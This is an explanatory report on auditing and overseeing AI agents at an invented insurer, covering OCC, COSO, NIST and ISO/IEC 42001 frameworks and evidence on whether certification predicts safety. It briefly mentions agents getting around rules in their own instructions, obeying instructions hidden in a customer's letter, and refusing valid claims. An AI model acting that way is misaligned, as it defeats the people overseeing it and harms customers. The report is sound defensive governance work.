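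Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of human control. Human-in-the-loop means a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. At the insurer, payments above €1,000 have a human in the loop. Smaller payments could have one on the loop, but a person who can only watch payments leave would not qualify. An examiner can test human-in-the-loop control with planted cases and human-on-the-loop control with an unannounced drill.

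The amount of human involvement may depend on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible, and how many actions it takes. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day can do more damage than one that makes ten, but it also leaves reviewers less time for each payment. A bank could therefore cite high volume to justify either more human review or less, and an examiner should ask which it did.

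The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Factors that may affect a system's tier include its permissions, the sensitivity of its data, its effect on customers, how well people can explain its results, and the degree of human oversight. I think counting oversight is risky. A bank could place an agent in a low tier because people review its work, and then review it lightly because it is in a low tier. An examiner can avoid this circular reasoning by first rating the agent as though nobody reviewed it. The bank could then lower the tier only as far as its reviewers' measured detection rate justifies.

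Testing can also vary in range, rigor, frequency and independence with the importance of the use. Morrison Foerster notes that for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may test how it detects a failure, suspends the system, recovers and continues its business. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average results. Internal audit, the third of the three lines, belongs to the assurance pillar, which is meant to provide evidence that the controls continue to work. An examiner could therefore watch internal auditors repeat one of their own tests to see whether they can do more than read the claims department's reports.

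The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC (2026) similarly promised no supervisory criticism of banks that don't comply with its earlier guidance on model risk management, which covers more conventional systems. Banks must still operate safely and obey the law, whether or not they use AI. An examiner who finds agents making illegal lending decisions can act under lending law, but a bank doesn't break a rule by having no risk tiers. Banks will probably prepare for the framework's questions anyway, since their examiners may ask them.

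### Where agents strain the frameworks

Auditors have traditionally tested automated controls less than human ones. If a program blocks one payment above the limit, it should block the next one too, so a single test can be enough as long as nobody changes the program. An agent can give different answers to the same question. One that settles 98 percent of claims correctly will pass a single test 98 percent of the time, so the auditor learns very little from that test. The insurer should therefore enforce its payment limit in ordinary software and use samples to test the agents' judgment. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 154 executives. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS advises placing security limits outside the agent, because the agent might misinterpret or get around rules in its own instructions.

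A conventional audit also starts from a list of things that can go wrong, with a control for each. No one can complete that list for an agent that chooses its own steps. The insurer can instead limit the agent's effects, whatever steps it takes, for example by allowing payments only to accounts that belong to a customer with an open claim. This works less well when the insurer's agents deal with agents at a repair company or another insurer. Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can produce failures that no single organization's controls can cover. The insurer's auditor has no right to inspect the other company's logs unless a contract grants it.

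Model updates cause a third problem. Suppose the vendor replaces the model every three months. The auditor's sample of 60 payments then includes about 15 from each version. If all 15 from the latest version are correct, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that this version gets fewer than 18 percent of payments wrong.

COSO wants companies to reassess risks before such a change affects operations, and to obtain notice from vendors where necessary. In one of its illustrative cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. A quarterly check revealed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. COSO presents this as a success, but with a quarterly check, the worse version could have been in use for almost three months before anyone noticed.

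### Testing all the time

Supporters of these frameworks can reply that auditors don't have to wait for the annual audit. COSO recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic deeper reviews, with set triggers for retraining a system or restoring an earlier version.

Every working night, the insurer could have its agents settle 200 different past claims in a copy of the system and compare the results with the answers experienced staff have already decided are right. If the agents normally get 2 percent wrong, they will make about four errors a night. An alarm set at eight errors would go off by chance on about 5 percent of nights, or 12 times a year. If an update doubled the error rate, the alarm would go off on just over half of the nights, so the insurer would usually know within two days. COSO gives an example of a forecasting model that is retrained or rolled back only after two bad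 periods in a row. With that rule, the insurer would have less than one false alarm a year but would take about five nights on average to notice the doubled error rate.

This tests the agents but not the people who review their work, so the insurer would still have to plant bad cases in the reviewers' queue throughout the year. The computer comparison of payments and approvals could also run every night, which would have revealed the first outage the same evening.

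An organization that tests continuously must decide how many errors to accept. Since AI systems are probabilistic, COSO suggests that organizations may increasingly judge them by tolerances on several measures, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. Tolerances are reasonable for an agent's judgments, which nobody expects to be perfect, but would be a mistake for exact rules. A payment above €1,000 without approval is a failure even if it is the only one in 75,000, because ordinary software can prevent every such payment. COSO also lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated processing, so an assessor should plot each tolerance over the past year and ask who approved each increase.

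Slow approval can also weaken oversight. In the AWS interviews, some organizations still applied review processes designed for six-month IT programs to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and their agents then run outside every control the auditor tests. AWS sells AI services and has an interest in faster approval, but its advice for agents fits well with continuous testing. It recommends starting with human approval, widening an agent's autonomy once the agent has proved reliable, and keeping the option of narrowing it again.

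## What the NIST and ISO standards require, and what a certificate shows

Accountants and bank examiners adapted older rules to AI, but standards bodies have written documents specifically for it. Companies that describe their AI oversight often mention NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has no official certificate, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which has one. If a vendor advertises both to the invented insurer, the insurer needs to know what the vendor had to do to make each claim.

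### NIST's risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organizations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It has four functions:

- **Govern**: set policies, assign roles and build habits for managing risk across the whole organization.
- **Map**: work out what a particular system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
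- **Measure**: choose ways to test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage**: decide which risks to act on, then act, including when something goes wrong.

Each function is divided into outcomes, which describe what a well-run organization would have in place. The table paraphrases five outcomes that matter to a deployer and applies them to the invented insurer.

| Outcome | What the insurer could point to | What would still be unknown |
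|---|---|---|
| The organization keeps an inventory of its AI systems | A list of 60 agents | Why 63 software accounts made payments |
| It defines, assesses and documents human oversight | A procedure for approving payments above €1,000 | How many bad payments reviewers catch |
| Someone is responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves, and has the means to do it | A named manager and a stop button | Whether a stop takes 15 minutes or 90 |
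| It monitors systems after deployment, with plans for overrides, incidents, recovery and changes | A monitoring plan and last month's dashboard | Whether anyone acts on the dashboard |
| It tells the relevant people, including those affected, about incidents and errors | A template letter to customers | Whether the insurer could work out whom to send it to |

An insurer that plants 60 mistakes and finds that its reviewers catch 42 of them is doing what the NIST framework's Measure function recommends. But the framework sets no minimum, so the insurer has to decide whether 70 percent is good enough.

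NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework. A vendor that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" is usually reporting its own opinion or that of a consultant it hired. The insurer can ask who did the review, which outcomes they examined and what they found missing, since a review that found nothing missing probably wasn't thorough.

The 2023 text is still current, but NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that a revision is under way. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which have little to do with supervising agents. NIST may also make other changes. It has published a supplement on generative AI (2024) and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure (April 2026).

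### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

NIST asked practitioners, in effect, whether a company would know how to follow the framework's advice on monitoring. In April and May 2025, it held two small workshops, with 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 people. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' comments and passages from the 87 papers in their review into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column are from the invented insurer.

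| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Nightly tests on 200 past claims |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes that the approval software was down |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Whether agents obey instructions hidden in a customer's letter |
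| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply to it? | Whether refusal letters contain what the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether customers in one district get less than those in another |

The main finding is that people agree on the need for monitoring but have few validated methods for it. Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Many also lacked reliable correct answers to check a system's output against. Seeded tests avoid this last problem because the assessor knows what is wrong with each planted case.

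Reviewers' detection rate fits best under human factors, but most of the gaps that Rao and colleagues list there concern what users want, how they behave and whether they give feedback. A claims reviewer is paid to find an agent's mistakes, which is a different job from using a chatbot. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

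Participants also had trouble hiring experts and training existing staff, and they noted that keeping a person in the loop raises costs. They cited Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are under pressure to do well on it. If the insurer paid reviewers a bonus for each planted case they caught, the reviewers might learn to recognize the dummy customers instead of the mistakes. The workshops did not settle who should monitor a system and who should fix the problems found, which is one more reason for a deployer to assign those duties in its contract with the vendor.

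This is evidence of what practitioners believe is missing, and doesn't measure how well any organization monitors its systems. It is also somewhat old, since the review stopped collecting papers in June 2025. Some methods may exist under other names. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that useful research may be "framed differently", and the experiments on baggage and cancer screening seem to me a good example. Researchers in those fields have studied how people miss rare targets for decades, and hardly any of their work mentions AI.

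### Agent standards that are still on the way

None of this was written specifically for agents. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a program to fill that gap, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It has three parts: helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agents' security and identity. Any resulting guidelines will be voluntary. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead".

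Much of NIST's early work involved gathering input rather than issuing guidance. It requested information about agent security, with responses due in March, and planned sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries, including finance. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early because the resulting standards may later influence what buyers require and what supervisors do.

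The work on identity is the most relevant to a deployer's oversight because it could help with the problem of agents that share one login. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked what it should cover. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a November conference talk. NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts on agent identity. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, appeared in late October.

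A separate NIST project may eventually give assessors something more detailed. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. (NIST renamed the project in October, when federal agencies switched from "AI" to "SI".)

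| Work | Published | Still pending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Version 1.0, a generative AI supplement, a concept note on critical infrastructure | The revised framework and the critical infrastructure supplement |
| Agent identity | Concept paper, blog posts | The project that the paper proposed |
| Control overlays | A general concept paper (August 2025) and an outline for predictive AI (January 2026) | Both agent overlays, neither of which was on the project's page in late October |
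| Incidents | Ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, and a workshop report | Updated response guidelines, and a clearer split of duties between developers, deployers and users |

NIST hasn't yet issued its controls for AI agents, so an assessor can't check the insurer against them. The assessor can instead apply NIST's existing catalogue, which already covers logins, permissions, logs and backups, to each agent as if it were a new employee.

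Even when finished, the overlays will cover only part of the problem, because they aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An agent that refuses a valid claim while using its own login and staying within its permissions might not breach any of these.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. As a management-system standard, it concerns how an organization runs its processes, not how well a product performs. It covers organizations that use AI as well as those that build it, so both the insurer and its vendor could seek a certificate.

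The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. At the insurer, they would work roughly like this:

- **Context (clause 4)**: decide which parts of the business and which AI systems the management system covers.
- **Leadership (5)**: adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Planning (6)**: assess risks, choose controls and set objectives.
- **Support (7)**: provide the people, skills and documents.
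- **Operation (8)**: carry out the plans, and repeat the risk and impact assessments when something changes.
- **Performance evaluation (9)**: measure how the system is doing, run internal audits and have top management review the results.
- **Improvement (10)**: correct what went wrong and check that the correction worked.

Annex A lists 38 controls on subjects such as roles, event logs, data quality, incident communication and suppliers. A company compares them with the risks it has found and can leave some out. In a document called the statement of applicability, it lists the controls it uses and explains why it left out the others.

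The company also chooses the certificate's scope. If 20 of the insurer's 60 agents handle household claims and the rest handle motor claims, the insurer could have only its management of the household agents certified. Its website could then truthfully advertise the certificate, even though it doesn't cover the other 40 agents. An auditor can object to a scope that makes no sense, but the scope can be narrow. A vendor's certificate, like its SOC 2 report, doesn't cover the insurer's six reviewers.

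An assessor should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate. The statement of applicability is often more informative. If the insurer had excluded the control on event logs, for instance, I would want to read the reason first.

### How a company gets and keeps the certificate

Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and they audit the company in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and checks whether it is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and looks at records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The auditor then reports any requirements the company doesn't meet, which are called nonconformities. To get a certificate, the company must correct the major ones and have an acceptable plan for correcting the minor ones.

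The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before it expires. If the insurer's vendor replaced its model every three months, the agents would run on about 12 versions in that time, and the auditor would visit during about four of them. The gaps between visits matter less than they would in a product test, because the auditor is examining how the insurer handles changes. But the auditor should pick a few model changes made between visits and ask for the risk assessment for each.

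A certificate's value depends on the body that issued it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, on top of the general rules for certifying any management system. It covers what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can check certification bodies against these rules. The insurer should find out whether the body that issued a vendor's certificate is accredited specifically for ISO/IEC 42001, because accreditation for information security wouldn't show that its auditors understand AI.

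ISO/IEC 42001 covers human oversight only briefly. The guidance accompanying its controls suggests having human reviewers check a system's outputs, with the authority to override them. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, covers how people can take control of automated AI systems. Separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a draft in 2025. Because it would contain only recommendations, a company couldn't fail an audit for ignoring it.

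### Where the standard asks for a result

ISO/IEC 42001 mostly requires companies to have processes. A few requirements also set conditions that must hold in practice, though the company usually decides how much is enough to meet them.

| What an assessor wants to know | What the standard requires | Process or result? | What remains to be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Decide what skills people need and make sure they have them | Partly a result: people must be competent, by the company's own definition | The reviewers' load and waiting times |
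| Detection | Decide what to measure, how and when; evaluate the results; keep event logs | Process, except that the logs have to exist | Detection and false-alarm rates |
| Containment | Plan how to operate and monitor the system, and how to tell users about incidents | Process, with no time limit | Time to containment |
| Rollback | Plan for repairs and updates | Process, with no duty to show that the company can undo an agent's action | The results of a restore test |
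| Accountability | Assign roles, divide duties with suppliers and customers, let staff raise concerns | The duties must exist and people must know about them | Whether the named person has the time and power to stop an agent |

Suppose the insurer plans to measure oversight by counting approvals each month. The auditor finds 12 monthly reports, each signed by a manager, and a record of a meeting where the directors discussed them. On that evidence, the insurer may well meet the requirement. A good auditor would question whether a count of approvals is a sensible measure, but the standard doesn't require the auditor to test the oversight by planting a bad claim.

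Under the same clauses, the insurer could also set far better objectives, such as that reviewers catch at least 85 percent of planted mistakes and that staff stop a faulty group of agents within 20 minutes. The standard expects objectives to be measurable where practicable. Once the insurer has written these down, the auditor can ask for the test results and, if they show 70 percent and 90 minutes, ask what the insurer is doing about the shortfall. A buyer who wants to know what a certificate shows about results should therefore read the vendor's objectives.

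### An invented company that mostly conformed

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to quantify how far apart conformity and good evidence can be. The study is easy to misquote because its data come from a fictional company.

The researchers divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 requirements and wrote an audit question for each. They then invented Meridian Robotics, a company that makes and operates autonomous mobile robots, and wrote the documents an auditor might see there, including risk records, procedures, a statement of applicability and minutes of management reviews. They gave Meridian strong conventional safety practices, such as an independent emergency stop and tested stopping distances, but weaker management of AI. The company did not monitor how its AI models performed in use, had not defined its procedures for human oversight and remote operation, and had no evidence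 for some controls it had recorded as implemented. The network that carried the robots' stop messages was outside the scope.

An assessor answered all 159 questions from these documents, and software applied fixed rules to the answers. Meridian conformed on 143 questions, or 89.9 percent. Of the other 16, seven were major nonconformities, eight were minor, and one was an opportunity for improvement.

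The second step was to score the practice behind each requirement from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- **Traceability**: can someone link the practice to responsible people, decisions and evidence?
- **Operationalization**: do people carry it out consistently?
- **Monitoring**: does anyone check that it works?
- **Improvement**: do problems lead to changes?
- **Integration**: does it fit with the other parts of the system that it affects?

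A requirement counted as "high assurance" if the last three scores averaged at least 2.5. Of the 143 conforming requirements, 49 (34.3 percent) reached that level.

The invented insurer's approval rule shows how a requirement can be found conforming and still score low. Reviewers log in under their own names and follow the rule every day, which might earn 3 for traceability and 3 for operationalization. But a manager only glances at the results occasionally (1), makes changes informally (1), and has partly coordinated the rule with the payment system (2). The last three scores average 1.33, which Surve and colleagues would class as low. If the insurer began monthly seeded tests and acted on the results, monitoring and improvement might both rise to 3 and the average to 2.67, which is high, yet the audit finding could be "conforming" both before and after the change.

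The 2.5 threshold and the choice of three dimensions were the researchers' own, so they tried four alternatives:

| Definition of high assurance | Conforming requirements that reach it, out of 143 |
|---|---|
| Average of the last three scores is at least 2.5 (the original) | 49 (34.3%) |
| Same average, at least 2.25 | 63 (44.1%) |
| Same average, at least 2.75 | 32 (22.4%) |
| Average of at least 2.5, and none of the three below 2 | 43 (30.1%) |
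| Average of all five scores is at least 2.5 | 66 (46.2%) |

Under every definition, more than half of the conforming requirements fell short. But the scores were the same under each definition, so the range of 22.4 to 46.2 percent doesn't include uncertainty about the scoring. One analyst wrote the questions, and nobody has tested whether a second assessor would give similar scores.

A larger problem with using the figure as evidence about real companies is that the researchers wrote weak monitoring into Meridian's documents, then used a definition of assurance that depends heavily on monitoring. The average monitoring score was 1.86, compared with 2.78 for traceability. A different invented company would have produced a different percentage. Surve and colleagues clearly present the figures as a description of their test case, not an estimate of how common such weaknesses are.

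The 89.9 percent also doesn't mean that the fictional company passed, because a real company with seven major nonconformities would have to correct them before it got a certificate. So the study doesn't show that a certified company, even a fictional one, had weak assurance on two-thirds of its requirements. Correcting the nonconformities might also have raised some of the low scores.

A finding of conformity can rest on strong or weak evidence, so an audit report that gives only the finding leaves out something a buyer would want to know. For any control that conforms, an assessor at the insurer can also ask who checks that it works, what they last found, and what changed as a result. If nobody can answer, the control may still work. As Surve and colleagues point out, a low score means that the evidence is thin. Even with a high score, the insurer wouldn't know what share of mistakes its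 reviewers catch.

The assessor listed none of Meridian's seven major nonconformities under human supervision, even though the company had no defined procedures for it. The assessor may have recorded that weakness under general governance or graded it as minor. Either way, someone who looked only for major findings about human supervision would have missed it.

### The robotaxi test

Surve and colleagues also applied their questions to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but then began a programmed maneuver to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The remote assistance staff couldn't intervene before the maneuver finished.

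Public records were enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities, which isn't surprising, since accident investigators write about what failed. The method was more useful for separating kinds of failure. Cruise's incomplete communication about the accident and the car's pullover maneuver both counted as major nonconformities, but the first calls for better disclosure and the second for different control software.

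The questions about human supervision were whether remote staff had the time, authority and technical means to keep the car still. An unannounced drill at the insurer would test much the same things. But the researchers knew how the accident had happened when they scored the records, so the exercise can't show that an audit beforehand would have found the problem.

### The case for the standard

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly object that much of this criticism faults the standard for not being a product test. Its purpose is to get companies to manage AI deliberately, which many don't. A company has to list its AI systems, name an owner and turn on logging before anyone can test whether actions are traceable or time how long it takes to stop an agent. A company that has prepared for the audit has probably done most of that work, and Surve and colleagues themselves describe conformity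 as an essential baseline.

The standard also makes companies easier to compare. Suppose the insurer is choosing between three vendors, and each has written a 40-page account of its responsible AI program that emphasizes what it does best. If all three are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, outside auditors have at least held them to the same clauses, and the insurer can compare their statements of applicability. The comparison fails if one certificate covers a whole company and another covers a single office, but the insurer can see that from the certificates' scopes.

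The regular reviews that certification requires are also useful. Without a certificate to protect, a company that set up its agents in a hurry may never revisit its risk assessment. Internal audits, management reviews and a yearly external audit set dates by which someone has to check it. Assigning duties to named people helps too, because when a problem such as the insurer's 12-minute wait for permission to stop an agent comes up in a review, a particular person has to explain it.

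There is also a good reason the standard sets no detection rate. Reviewers who catch 70 percent of mistakes may be adequate for €50 refunds but quite inadequate for refused medical claims. Participants in NIST's workshops similarly said that monitoring depends heavily on the use. Any single rate would be too strict for some companies and too lax for others, and the latter would still advertise that they had met it.

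The standard leaves the targets to the company because the company knows its own risks. I find this persuasive as a defense of the standard, but less so as a reason to rely on the certificate alone. If the insurer or its vendor never sets a target for what its reviewers catch, there will be no such target even with a certificate.

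## Whether audits and certificates predict safe deployment

A company choosing between two AI vendors would like to know whether the certified one will have fewer failures. That depends on the certificate's predictive validity, the degree to which a good assessment result goes with fewer or smaller failures later. Measuring this requires comparing real assessment results with what happened afterwards, which is impossible using only the text of a standard or a fictional company like the one in CEDAR-42001.

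### What a convincing study would need

Suppose researchers want to find out whether deployers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer incidents. They would need four things:

- **Deployers with and without the certificate.** If every company in the study has one, there is nothing to compare.
- **Comparable exposure.** The invented insurer's 60 agents take 3 million actions in a year of 250 working days. A competitor with five such agents takes 250,000. If each company has one incident, the competitor's rate is 12 times as high.
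- **The same way of recording incidents.** One company may count every wrong payment, while another counts only those that reach the newspapers.
- **Assessment results that come before the incidents.** A company may tighten its oversight and get certified because of an incident, which would make the certificate look harmful.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can do this well for AI deployers yet. ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that even the oldest certificates have a record of three years at most. Companies also choose whether to seek one, so the two groups probably differ from the start. Audit results are hard to get as well. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, write that most AI audits publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because clients insist on confidentiality. They conclude that nobody can measure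 how effective the audit process is. (They work at BABL AI, a company that performs such audits.)

Incident data may be an even bigger obstacle. According to Reid and colleagues, researchers often don't agree on how to measure failure rates, even for single agents. Victims may not know anything happened, as in Anthropic's testing incidents, so a survey would miss some cases.

Other fields have compared audits with outcomes for much longer, and their studies are the best guide to what an AI audit might achieve.

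### Why certified companies might have better records

If certified deployers turned out to have fewer incidents, there would be three possible explanations.

The first is selection, meaning that careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. In a hypothetical group of 100 careful and 100 careless deployers, 4 percent of the careful ones and 16 percent of the careless ones have an incident each year. Eighty of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones get certified, and none of them changes its practices as a result. The yearly incident rate would then be 6.4 percent among certified companies and 13.6 percent among uncertified ones, so the certificate would appear to cut incidents by about half even though it had no effect.

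The second explanation is that preparing for the audit, or fixing what the auditor finds, improves the company's oversight.

The third is a difference in reporting. A manager who wants a clean record before the next audit may file an incident as a "processing delay". But an honest audit can raise the number of recorded incidents by making a company better at noticing them. Suppose 10 percent of uncertified deployers have an incident in a year and notice 45 percent of them, while 5 percent of certified deployers have one and notice 90 percent. Both groups would report a rate of 4.5 percent, and the certificate would wrongly appear to make no difference. If the uncertified companies noticed only 30 percent, they would report 3 percent and look safer than the certified ones.

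Which explanation is right matters more to a regulator who wants to make certification compulsory than to a buyer. If a certificate works purely by selection, a buyer can still use it to identify careful vendors. Compulsory certification would remove that benefit, because careless vendors would have certificates too. Buyers should also be cautious once many customers demand a certificate, since careless vendors will then have a reason to get one.

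### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

Among standards with a long record, OHSAS 18001 is perhaps the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. It is a management-system standard for health and safety at work, and has since become the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires processes rather than results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

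They found evidence of both selection and improvement. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the improvement, the researchers used difference-in-differences, matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how their records changed over time. If a certified workplace went from ten injuries a year to seven while its match went from ten to nine, two of the three avoided injuries would be attributed to certification. By this method, certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 percent.

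BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces and treats the result as conclusive. BSI sells certification, and "conclusive" is too strong. A company that seeks a certificate may also hire a new safety manager or replace a dangerous machine in the same year, and matching on past records can't account for that. Employers also supply the injury data, so certification might have changed their reporting as well as their injury rates.

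Hedlund argues that companies committed to an older scheme, South Africa's NOSA 5-Star System, had fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries than manufacturing in general, but acknowledges many uncertainties. A comparison with a whole industry also can't show whether the scheme reduced injuries or safer companies were more likely to adopt it.

The OHSAS result is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001 because it suggests that a standard can reduce harm without setting targets for reducing it. But safety managers have long known how to prevent falls and crushed fingers, while practitioners told NIST that they often don't know what to monitor in an AI system. Injured workers also know they are injured, whereas a customer may never find out that an agent underpaid them.

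### Inspections chosen by lottery

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of selection if regulators randomly choose which workplaces to inspect. California's safety regulators did this for some firms in high-injury industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, published under the same title, reports that injuries fell by an average of 9.5 percent after an inspection and their cost fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or firm survival.

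The department nevertheless rates the causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery, so they chose the comparison group from all uninspected firms. Some of those firms may have been selected in the lottery but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. But the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, and the injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, which are harder for an employer to hide than entries in its own log.

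A larger lottery produced a smaller estimate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal program aimed at the most hazardous US workplaces outside construction. The lottery included 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. At those selected, injuries that kept someone off work fell by 3 percent over the inspection year and the next three years. Inspectors visited about 80 percent of the selected workplaces, where these injuries fell by about 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The *p*-value was 0.07, which means that if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7 percent of the time.

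This estimate may be too low, because inspectors also visited 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery within the next three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper on the program, estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The effect is modest in both estimates, and the later paper's longer period and different treatment of the late inspections may explain part of the difference between them.

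Johnson and colleagues also found that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Sending them to the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. Voluntary certification seems to send auditors to lower-risk workplaces instead, since the workplaces that adopted OHSAS 18001 were already safer. If AI certification works the same way, auditors will spend most of their time on deployers that have less need of auditing than the rest.

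An AI audit may also have weaker and shorter-lived effects than the safety inspections, which a government agency carried out as enforcement. A certification body can only withhold its certificate. The effects may be shorter-lived because a control that works with one model may not work with the next, whereas a machine guard ordered by an inspector will probably still be there in three years.

### Accredited hospitals

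In hospital accreditation, as in AI certification, outside experts visit an organization and examine mostly its structures and procedures. Hospitals also have a good outcome measure in patient deaths, which are officially recorded whether or not a hospital is accredited.

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, studied 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals. (This is not the Lam at BABL AI.) Independent organizations had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state inspectors reviewed the other 1,063.

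| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | No |
| Deaths within 30 days, six surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% | No |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | No |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Yes, in favor of state review |

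The researchers concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, but I think the first row is less clear. Its *p*-value of 0.03 would usually count as significant, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were making four main comparisons. A difference of 0.4 percentage points is four deaths per 1,000 medical admissions, which is a lot if accreditation caused it. But the state-reviewed hospitals were more often small, rural and without an intensive care unit. The researchers adjusted for size, location and patients' other illnesses, but some differences probably remained.

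The study has two other limits. Both groups of hospitals were inspected, so it compares one kind of inspection with another rather than with no inspection. The surveys took place from 2014 to 2017 but the admissions were from 2014, so some of the assessments came after the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The researchers also checked hospitals accredited in 2014 against outcomes from 2015.

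Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that a study of accreditation should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. This objection is fair and applies to AI too. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might reduce the number of untested model updates without making reviewers better at spotting a wrong payment. But if a vendor advertises the certificate as proof of safety, its customers are entitled to ask whether it reduces harm.

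The wider literature leans in favor of accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, includes 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Positive results tend to be published more often, so the true balance may be less favorable. The studies that found lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of them found that patients were less likely to die in hospitals that met the standards more fully. The detailed findings of an AI audit may likewise be more informative than the certificate, which is the same whether a company passed easily or barely.

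*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which surveys them every three years, with 97 accredited by DNV, which visits every year and requires hospitals to meet ISO 9001, a quality-management standard. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and they were lower at the Joint Commission hospitals. With 24 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance. The study didn't adjust for other differences between the hospitals, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that a yearly ISO audit improves results.

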